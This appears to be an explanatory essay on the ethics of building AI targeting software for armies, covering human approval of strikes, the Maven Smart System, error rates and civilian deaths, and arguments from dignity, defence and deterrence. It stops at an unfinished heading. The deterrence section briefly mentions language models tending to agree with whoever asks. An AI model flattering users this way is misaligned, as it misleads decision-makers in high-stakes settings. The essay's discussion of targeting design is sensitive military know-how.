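# The ethics of building autonomous targeting software for military contractors, and what human approval of each strike changes

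## How targeting software works and where a person approves a strike

Targeting software detects, identifies, ranks or selects targets for an armed force, or matches weapons to them. Parts of this work have been automated for decades. Machine learning came into serious use around 2017, and AI is now integral to targeting in the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI.

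Private contractors write much of this software, so their engineers and researchers must consider whether it is morally right to build it, and whether the answer changes when a person must approve every engagement, meaning each attack on a single target. The answer depends in large part on how much the software has determined before anyone sees a target, and on what the person's approval then covers.

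### An example, and the jobs behind it

A contractor might sell an army a tool that finds vehicles in drone video and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles something the army is hunting, such as a mobile rocket launcher. The software sends the high-scoring vehicles one at a time to an officer's screen. Each is a nomination, a target that the software proposes for approval. The officer, who is the approver here, sees an image, a map position and the score, and must press "approve" before an attack can go ahead.

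The core of the tool is a detector, an image-recognition model. People draw boxes around vehicles in many thousands of frames of old footage and label each one, and training adjusts the model until its own boxes and labels match theirs. On new video, the model gives each box it draws a label and a score. Engineers choose a threshold, and the officer never sees detections that score below it. Raising the threshold shows the officer fewer farm lorries mislabelled as launchers but misses more real launchers. The score measures how closely a vehicle resembles the labelled examples. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such vehicles are launchers unless someone has checked the scores against new footage, and no score means that an attack would be lawful.

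Labellers, and whoever writes their instructions, decide what counts as a launcher. Their choices limit what the software can distinguish. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, explained that early in the project Microsoft found the finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the models, which sometimes had as few as three pixels to work with, could not. The military had hoped to tell men, women and children apart, which the label "person" did not help it do. Manson adds that the models have improved since.

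The engineers who train the detector choose its data and its threshold. Designers decide whether the officer sees a still or ten seconds of video, whether the screen shows the detector's score or only a coloured box, and whether the "reject" button is as large as the "approve" button. Testers find out how often the detector is wrong, and whether it does worse over snow, at dusk or against an enemy who hangs nets over lorries. Integration engineers connect the tool to the drone feeds, to the army's maps and lists of protected sites, and to the units that fire. For weapons with autonomous functions, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and realistic testing that allows for an adversary who adapts.

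### The steps of a strike

Armies had procedures for choosing targets long before they had detectors. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's procedure, in which staff narrow a large pool of candidates by applying a series of tests. Political leaders apply the first test by deciding which kinds of target may enter the process.

Targeting starts with collecting data from drones, satellites, radar receivers and intercepted communications. People decide where to point the sensors. Software is especially well suited to the next step, detection, because there is far more video and signals data than analysts can watch. It also helps identify objects by comparing their shape or emissions with the profiles of known types. Analysts build a file on each candidate target, covering where it is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. Software can help corroborate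 the file. For example, Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address before it raises an alert. Sari argues that judging whether a source is credible is harder to automate because it is difficult to reduce to a formula.

Staff then ask whether the candidate is a lawful military target and whether the force's own rules of engagement permit an attack. NATO calls this step validation, and it puts the candidate on the target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Staff next rank the validated targets by the commander's aims, choose a weapon for each, and estimate the expected civilian harm. Software has moved quickly into this stage. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their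 own.

After that, a commander with the necessary authority approves the target, and it goes to a unit for attack. Before firing, the unit must positively identify the target, which means confirming by eye or sensor that what it is about to attack is the target on the list. After the attack, analysts use new imagery and reports to assess the damage, and their findings inform the next round of targeting.

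NATO calls this slow version deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late for that process, such as a launcher that has just rolled out of a shed. Staff apply the same tests, but faster, less formally and often in less detail. The drone-video tool supports dynamic targeting. When its officer presses "approve", that single action may have to serve as validation, approval and positive identification, which the deliberate process assigns to different people at different times.

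According to Sari, no existing system automates the whole sequence, though tools now do part of the work at every stage. Some arrangements use the software to inform a decision that is still open, while others leave the operator little to do but confirm.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The drone-video tool is a decision-support system because it proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. Sari distinguishes such systems from weapons on the grounds that at least one human decision always comes between their output and any use of force. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counts as decision support any software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information, and most of that software has nothing to do with choosing targets.

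An autonomous weapon also carries out the attack. The Department of Defense defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The draft text that diplomats were negotiating in Geneva in June 2026 uses a similar definition. Despite the similar wording, Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the term still has no settled meaning. The American definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive that contains it. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned the memorandum in a letter to the defence secretary.

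People in the field usually sort these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, no engagement goes ahead until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead unless a supervising person stops it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a definition of the remaining case, a human out of the loop, as a weapon that selects targets and applies force with no human input. If the responsible officer is distracted, overloaded or asleep, the attack does not happen with a human in the loop, but it does with a human on the loop. American policy accordingly counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it.

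One such weapon, the Phalanx, is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once a crew switches it on, it searches for, detects, assesses and tracks threats, fires, and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. Crews can intervene, so the human is on the loop, but they have little time to do so when a missile is seconds away. Guns of this kind have drawn less alarm than newer designs, partly because they fire at missiles and military aircraft, which are military targets by nature, and operate where there are few civilians.

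The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Operators choose an area and launch the Harpy into it. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human approval.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain" in comments to the military news site Task & Purpose. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. His distinction is a fair summary of the policy argument, but the engineering difference can be small. Tan points out that some weapons in service could run autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by policy. If developers removed the "approve" button from the drone-video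 tool and sent the detector's output straight to a munition, they would have an autonomous weapon with the same labels, training and error rate as before.

A tool that only proposes targets is not a weapon, so rules for weapon systems do not clearly apply to it. Some members of Congress want rules for these tools too. Draft language for the House defence bill would have the Pentagon set guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

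### What the person approves

"A human approves every strike" can describe very different arrangements. An officer might look at one launcher parked behind a barn and approve an attack on it. An officer might instead approve a class of target, such as any launcher of a given model, and leave the system to find them. Or the approval might cover anything the system recognises as hostile within a marked area until six o'clock. In the last two cases, the officer has approved a search rather than a specific engagement, and cannot know how many attacks will follow or what the targets will be.

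A weapon's hardware shows little about what a person approved, as two weapons that home on radar illustrate. A crew can fire an anti-radiation missile at one known air-defence radar. The missile uses the radar's emissions to improve its aim, but people picked the target. The Harpy also follows emissions, but its operators choose only a type of radar and a search area. Sari notes that a homing missile becomes more like the Harpy when its users widen the release settings so that the seeker may attack any target of a given class within a search area. The Phalanx crew approves firing within a section of sky for as long as the gun is on.

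The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A formation is a difficult case for requiring approval of each engagement, because one approval covers several attacks, although the operator could at least have looked at the tanks first. Tan asks, among other things, how broad a "group" may be.

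None of these definitions measures how carefully the person looked. Some delegations in Geneva have objected to the current draft for this reason. They argue that if "selecting" a target means giving it final approval, a system would not count as an autonomous weapon even if a human merely rubber-stamped its proposals. Sari agrees that this is a valid concern. He proposes reading "selection" broadly, to include the identifying and sifting that come before final approval, and then asking which of those tasks people did and which the machine did. By that test, the officer and the drone-video tool share the selection, because the officer makes the final choice from a set that the detector and its threshold have already narrowed.

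### The three duties of an attacker

The law of war, much of it in a 1977 treaty called Additional Protocol I, places three duties on those who attack. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters, military objects, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take practical care beforehand, above all by doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

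Judging proportionality means weighing harm to civilians against the value of hitting a military target, so someone must first establish that the target is military. Even when the officer is satisfied that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher, the attack may be unlawful if the launcher stands beside a block of flats. A detector trained only to recognise launchers provides no information about the people in those flats.

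Verification also concerns the particular person or object under attack. In Sari's example, someone can know that rocket launchers are military objects without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding how the law applies to it, and identifying the individual person or object. The drone-video tool helps a good deal with gathering information and with identification. The officer still has to decide how far to trust the score and whether the law allows an attack on this vehicle now.

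The treaty places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted it, Switzerland and Austria took this to mean senior commanders. The prevailing view is now much broader. The British military manual applies the duty even to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as he has some discretion. An officer who can actually reject a strike in the software has that discretion, so the duty applies to him too.

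### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented targeting system in current use is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds and runs for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone footage with computer vision. Google was an early partner but left after its staff protested. Palantir makes the platform and map screen, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others have supplied the AI that recognises objects. Manson describes the screen to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map covered in white dots that each show an object's position and elevation, what it is and whose side it is on.

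Maven covers nearly every step of a strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and proposed the route of attack and the munitions. The military had added Claude, a language model from Anthropic, in late 2024, which let commanders generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the targets by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. By May 2026, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

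Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems, and that commanders could now go from identifying a target to acting on it in a single program. He was praising the change, which clearly saves time. But passing a target from one system or office to another also gives someone new a chance to look at it, and the merger removes some of those chances unless the military deliberately restores them.

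Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. The count is uncertain, since Manson spoke of more than 25,000 accounts at the end of March. It also includes many people who never choose a target, because the platform handles troop records, logistics and supply too. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, describes the platform as a general replacement for older data systems. The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, who gives the ceiling of Palantir's contract as nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Harper (2026),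 in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, reported in November that the Coast Guard is also pursuing the system.

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows for more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on internal documents that Bloomberg had seen.

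Stanley credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, whose opening day included the strike on a girls' school in Minab. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Klare says human officers "supposedly" review every target before the order to strike. The average does not show how long any one officer had, because many can work at once, Stanley did not say how many shared the reviewing, and some targets will have been on file for years.

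## The moral case for building it

People who defend this work say that targeting software can reduce wrongful killings, keep soldiers out of danger, help a country under attack, and deter attacks. The first claim is largely about how well the software works, so evidence can test it. The other three depend more on who has the software and which war they are fighting.

### Fewer wrongful deaths

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. As *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) summarises it, Arkin argues that AI systems often have more information about their surroundings than a soldier does, and that they do not act from fear, anger, revenge, misplaced loyalty or the wish to survive. He concludes that they are likely to break the laws of war less often than people do.

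The argument rests on three premises. Soldiers commit a good share of wrongful killings because they are frightened, angry or badly informed. A machine can avoid those failings without adding worse ones. And armies with such machines will kill fewer people wrongly overall. Anyone who accepts all three has a strong reason to build the software.

A soldier at a checkpoint who is unsure about an approaching car may shoot out of fear, because waiting could get him killed, whereas a robot can wait. The philosopher Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, that losing a machine does no direct moral harm, so armies could require more certainty before it fires. He also cites an engineering proposal for a machine that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them.

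This reasoning fits autonomous weapons better than decision support. An officer who approves strikes from a drone feed is usually far from the fighting and has little to fear, but he can still be tired, angry or under pressure, and the approval step leaves the decision with him. The moral case for building decision support therefore rests mostly on better information.

Members of the Maven team have cited particular incidents to make that case. During the American withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. One team member later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".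 Both claims are guesses about what would have happened.

A Google engineer who opposed Maven complained that its supporters say it will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that AI can save lives by quickly spotting civilians and warning signs that people miss, but he adds that the net effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear.

Machines also fail for reasons unrelated to emotion. Pfaff describes a program that some American units in Iraq used to choose the safest routes for convoys, based on records of past attacks. It once recommended a road that had been among the most dangerous in the area. Convoys had stopped using it, so the data contained no recent attacks there. A convoy followed the recommendation, and American soldiers died in an attack.

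### How accurate Maven is

Project Maven has for years been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests, so much of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from reporting, and most of the figures are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites the earliest figure, which is also one of the highest. It comes from a report that the first detector identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began in December 2017.

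Manson's reporting describes much worse results in those years. In Somalia, more than half of the early detections were wrong, according to Kraus. The first generation of models scored below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which relays figures from the book. Differences in location may partly explain the gap between these numbers and the early 80%. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

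In test results made public in February 2024, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. The corps had been testing AI targeting since 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

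Newer claims are more favourable but include no numbers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image-recognition models in 2022, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved them to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports dramatic improvement since 2024 and says the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rate. Image recognition has advanced a great deal, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to Maven in late 2026, but it would be just as unwise to assume the problem has gone away. Manson told NPR (2026) that officials' assurances about controlling AI errors need continual testing. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she said that target recognition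 had not succeeded on the autonomous drones she investigated, partly because the developers struggled to fit the models to many kinds of aircraft.

None of these percentages gives the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. A single accuracy figure combines missed tanks, which don't endanger civilians, with false alarms, which may get someone killed. A person also reviews the detections, so the share of wrong strikes depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that the approver rejects. A detector that is worse than an analyst could still help a team by pointing out things nobody had time to look for.

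A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful death. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men in it died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly and the attack still killed civilians.

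### What happened in Somalia

Shabibi wrote his analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and published it jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts below are the article's, as reported by Bot Mutiny, and the last row is calculated from them.

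| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Both the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike went up. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

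The figures cannot show that Maven caused any of this. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI, and other things changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. The earlier rules required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the new rules allowed American forces to attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. The looser rules covered only about the last nine months of the "before" period but all of the "after" period, so they alone could account for much of the rise.

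It is also unclear how much the troops in Somalia used the software. Kraus reports that special operators there at first found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

The counts have weaknesses too. Airwars rates a report of civilian harm as "fair" when it has at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed American strike (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts only these reports and the deaths that the military has confirmed, and puts the civilian toll since 2007 at between 91 and 167. The minimum for Shabibi's four years alone is 104, above the low end of that range, so his comparison probably includes weaker reports. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, has criticised Airwars for attributing some strikes to the United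 States based on vague references to "international partners". The official count has the opposite problem, since American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths.

If Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, the benefit was too small to distinguish from the effects of everything else that was changing. Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. The known cases in its favour, such as the account about Kabul, concern strikes in which the software played no part.

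Palantir has nevertheless made civilian protection part of its case. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence, avoiding wars and "the protection of civilians in the case of war". On the day the analysis appeared, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. The company may be right about what its software could do, but to support the claim, it would have to publish error rates or civilian deaths per strike, with and without the software.

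Such a claim is becoming harder to check from outside. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, but that in 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

Software that makes each strike more accurate can still increase the number of wrongful strikes if it also leads an army to carry out many more strikes. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and 10% of them, or 10, are wrongful. If new software cuts the share to 5% but finds targets so fast that the army carries out 1,000 strikes, 50 will be wrongful.

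Halving the error rate offsets at most a doubling in the number of strikes. At a 5% error rate, the army would have to stop at 200 strikes to keep the number of wrongful ones at 10. To carry out 1,000 strikes with the same number of wrongful ones, it would need an error rate of 1%.

A tenfold rise in strikes is realistic. CSIS says that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. If forces use all the extra capacity, the error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the daily number of wrongful strikes level. Wrongful strikes also differ enormously in the harm they do. The strike on the school in Minab killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. That is more than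 twice the minimum death toll that Airwars recorded in Somalia in the two years after Maven arrived.

Commanders decide how many strikes to make, but an engineer who works on targeting software can foresee that its users will strike more, because speed is much of what the customer is buying. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The head of the geospatial agency said that one unit in an exercise had cut the time between sensing a target and attacking it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

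The argument that targeting software reduces wrongful deaths fails when the software leads to extra strikes that achieve little. If an army attacks less and less important targets because it has a long list and missiles ready, it wrongfully kills more people for no good reason.

The argument for building the software still holds when its strikes replace cruder ones. If the army would have made 1,000 strikes anyway, with poorer information and a 10% error rate, software with a 5% error rate reduces wrongful strikes from 100 to 50. If the software leads to extra strikes, those might also shorten the war. Suppose the army would otherwise make 100 strikes a month, 10 of them wrongful, and the faster campaign ends the war in one month with 50 wrongful strikes. The faster campaign then does less harm if the war would otherwise have lasted more than five months. In a war of defence, ending the war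 sooner may also save civilians whom the invader would have killed.

But military planners are often wrong about how long a war will last. In her conversation with Jon Bateman, Manson warned that people who set out to fight a short war often end up in a longer one, and that striking many targets quickly does not help if planners have misjudged the enemy's will to fight. Bateman recalled that the Pentagon has mistaken body counts for progress in the past. Knowing how accurate a detector is does little to settle the strategic question of whether more strikes will end a war sooner.

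### Protecting one's own soldiers

In a 2010 paper on drones, the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal danger that it could avoid while still achieving a just aim. He inferred that an army is ethically obliged to use a drone instead of a crewed aircraft for a just action if it can do so without losing much capability. On this view, drones are like spears, guns and tanks, which also let soldiers fight from a safer position.

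The principle extends easily to targeting software. Software that finds a rocket launcher before it fires protects the troops within the launcher's range, and the Phalanx protects a ship's crew. Strawser himself did not extend the principle to autonomous weapons, because he held that the objections to them are strong enough to override it.

Riesen thinks Strawser considered too few risks. Drone operators who are physically safe can still suffer from guilt, depression and post-traumatic stress, so Riesen thinks states should also avoid needless psychological and moral risk. He concludes that states should use autonomous weapons once these weapons comply with the laws of war just as well as weapons with a human in the loop. This argument counts against requiring approval of each engagement, because the approver would still bear the risks that Riesen wants to remove. It also depends on how well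 the weapons perform, so the uncertainty about their accuracy applies here too.

One objection is that leaders will go to war more readily if they expect few casualties on their own side. Riesen replies that the same could be said of any technology that makes fighting safer, and that the size of the effect is an empirical question. This means autonomous weapons are not a special case, but the effect could still be large, and someone who takes the objection seriously could conclude that drones have the same fault.

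Strawser limits his principle to just actions. The limit matters because, although soldiers waging a war of aggression also want to come home, protecting them while they attack increases the danger to the people they are attacking.

### Defending people under attack

A country that is unjustly attacked may defend itself, and other countries may help it. Defence requires weapons, so if the fighting is permissible, making weapons for it should be permissible too, provided that the defenders use them lawfully. A stronger version of the argument adds that someone with rare skills who can protect innocent people without unreasonable sacrifice may have a duty to help.

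Pfaff draws on a similar point by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who argues that the rules of war exist to permit defence against aggression as well as to limit suffering. Refusing to make any weapons also harms people if it leaves them unable to resist an invader.

Defenders of the work most readily cite Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, a team from the 18th Airborne Corps began using Maven to find Russian forces. At first the models performed poorly with snow and tanks. Manson recounted that the team gathered more satellite images, pressed Microsoft, Amazon and others for better algorithms, sometimes overnight, and trained them on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. By May, the Americans were regularly passing Ukraine what they called "points of interest", a name that avoided the word "target". According to Kraus, they sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. Once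 Ukraine had American rocket launchers with guided missiles, it could hit these points more easily.

If any recent war was a just war of defence, Ukraine's was, and the software helped its army find the invading forces. It is harder to say how much the software changed the course of the war. The locations it gave could be wrong by as much as 50 metres, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme. An error of that size may only waste a missile in a field, but it can lead to a strike on the wrong house in a town.

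Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, gave some suppliers a book about civilians who had tried to free Yazidi women from captivity under Islamic State. He believed that better intelligence from AI might have made an American rescue possible. It is hard to object to rescuing captives, but the same detection software would work equally well for an army with a worse aim.

### Deterrence

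The deterrence argument is that good targeting software can prevent wars. A government is less likely to invade a neighbour if it expects the defenders to find and destroy its forces quickly. If only aggressive states have the software, they can expect easier victories. Proponents conclude that states that would use it defensively should have it first, or at least not fall behind.

Pfaff makes this argument when he says the Pentagon has little choice but to develop military AI, given China's aim of leading the field by 2030. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you". The plan for Taiwan is one example. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Pacific, has said that swarms of autonomous and other craft could hold off a Chinese invasion for about a month, long enough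 for more American forces to arrive and for diplomats to work.

The claim is hard to test, because when no war happens, it is hard to know whether deterrence prevented one or nobody was going to start one. Deterrence can also fail if software misreads what the other side is doing, because a false alarm could start a war. Manson notes that AI might help tell a Chinese military exercise from the start of an invasion, but that language models tend to agree with the person asking and that several studies have found a tendency towards escalation.

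A Chinese engineer who believes that the United States is the likely aggressor can use the same argument to justify building the software for China. If an American and a Chinese engineer both accept the argument, both will build the software, and neither country will necessarily be safer. Anyone who thinks only one of them is right must say whose cause is just, which is again a question about the ethics of defence.

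### Who uses the software, and in which war

An engineer who relies on Strawser's principle, just defence or deterrence is therefore predicting how the customer will use the software. Maven shows how unreliable such predictions can be. The Pentagon began the project largely out of concern about a future war with China. Maven's first users included special forces in Somalia, and its most admired use was in defence of Ukraine. Kraus notes that in the first half of 2026, it reportedly supported the American war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president. Someone who joined in 2022 to help Ukraine might have improved tools that American forces later used in Iran.

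A company's part in military work does not always end when it leaves. After the staff protests of 2018, Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

The customer also decides whether better information protects anyone. Software that shows a school next to a target can save lives only if commanders hold back when they see it. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a database of records. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that no American rule requires a pause and an independent audit after a strike does grave harm to civilians. So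 the argument from fewer wrongful deaths also depends on the customer, though less than the other arguments do.

These arguments give some engineers much better reasons than others. A programmer who adapts a detector for Ukrainian air defence knows the war, the user and the kind of target, and can expect most of the targets to be missiles or drones headed for Ukrainian cities. Someone who improves target ranking on a general platform cannot be confident about any of these things, and so needs a reason to trust the customer across many possible wars, including ones a future government may choose to fight.

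## The moral case against building it, and which objections approval answers

Some opponents of targeting software hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. Others fear that accurate software will lead governments to start wars more readily and strike more often, and that worse governments will get hold of it. Requiring a person to approve every strike seems to answer the first objection directly. It does much less to address the other fears, because an approver judges one target at a time and has no say over the war.

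### Dignity

In a well-known statement of the dignity objection, the philosopher Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that morality, dignity, justice and law all forbid us to accept "an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn 2022, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*). Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, likewise held that a machine that selects people to kill reduces them to objects.

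The dignity objection would apply even if the drone-video tool fired by itself and only ever hit real launchers with enemy crews aboard. It holds that respecting a person's dignity requires whoever kills him to recognise him as a human being. A detector matches pixels to labels and cannot do that, so the crew would die without anyone having considered their deaths. Kahn compares this with a university using a robot to kill disease-carrying vermin in a derelict building it has bought. Few people would mind that, but many would mind an army treating human enemies the same way, because it seems to express contempt for them.

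The usual reply is that armies have long used weapons that fail the same test, such as cruise missiles and artillery. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) argues that a gunner who shells enemy positions does not know which soldiers are nearby, and those who die are the ones who happened to be there. Someone who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers has also decided to kill enemy soldiers, and the machine determines only which ones. A critic might answer that the gunner at least knows what it is to have a life to lose. Leveringhaus doubts that NATO's pilots in the Kosovo war were thinking mainly about the value of life when they bombed coordinates from 15,000 feet. He concludes that either all such killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

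Kahn goes further and argues that dignity can be a reason to use an autonomous weapon. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while a very advanced autonomous weapon would reliably tell civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if taking the position would prevent atrocities. He grants that killing by machine may express contempt for enemy soldiers, but he considers this less serious than violations of what he calls basic dignity, such as torture, enslavement and the failure to spare civilians. He admits that he asserts this ranking rather dogmatically, and he accepts that current weapons are too crude to meet his standard. Because his argument defends a possible future weapon, it is of limited help to an engineer deciding about a current one.

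Approval changes the objection a good deal. Kahn limits his discussion to weapons without meaningful human control, in a footnote reprinted in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023). Meaningful control usually means that a person has the information, time, understanding and power to decide for themselves. If an officer watching drone video sees three people working on a launcher and concludes that killing them is justified, a human being has considered their deaths. His approval adds very little if he sees a coloured box and a score of 0.9 and presses "approve" four seconds later.

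Months of this work may change even an attentive officer. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous violence dehumanises the people who dispense it as well as its targets, and that authorisation and routine make this worse. An officer who works through a queue of nominations under orders is exposed to both. Elke Schwarz's September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, describes responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force consider everyone it affects as human beings, not data points. Software designers can make that easier or harder, since they decide whether the screen shows the people around the launcher or only a box.

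Anyone who accepts the artillery comparison does not need an approval step to protect dignity, but those who reject it should require the approver to do much more than click to approve.

### Acting for the right reasons

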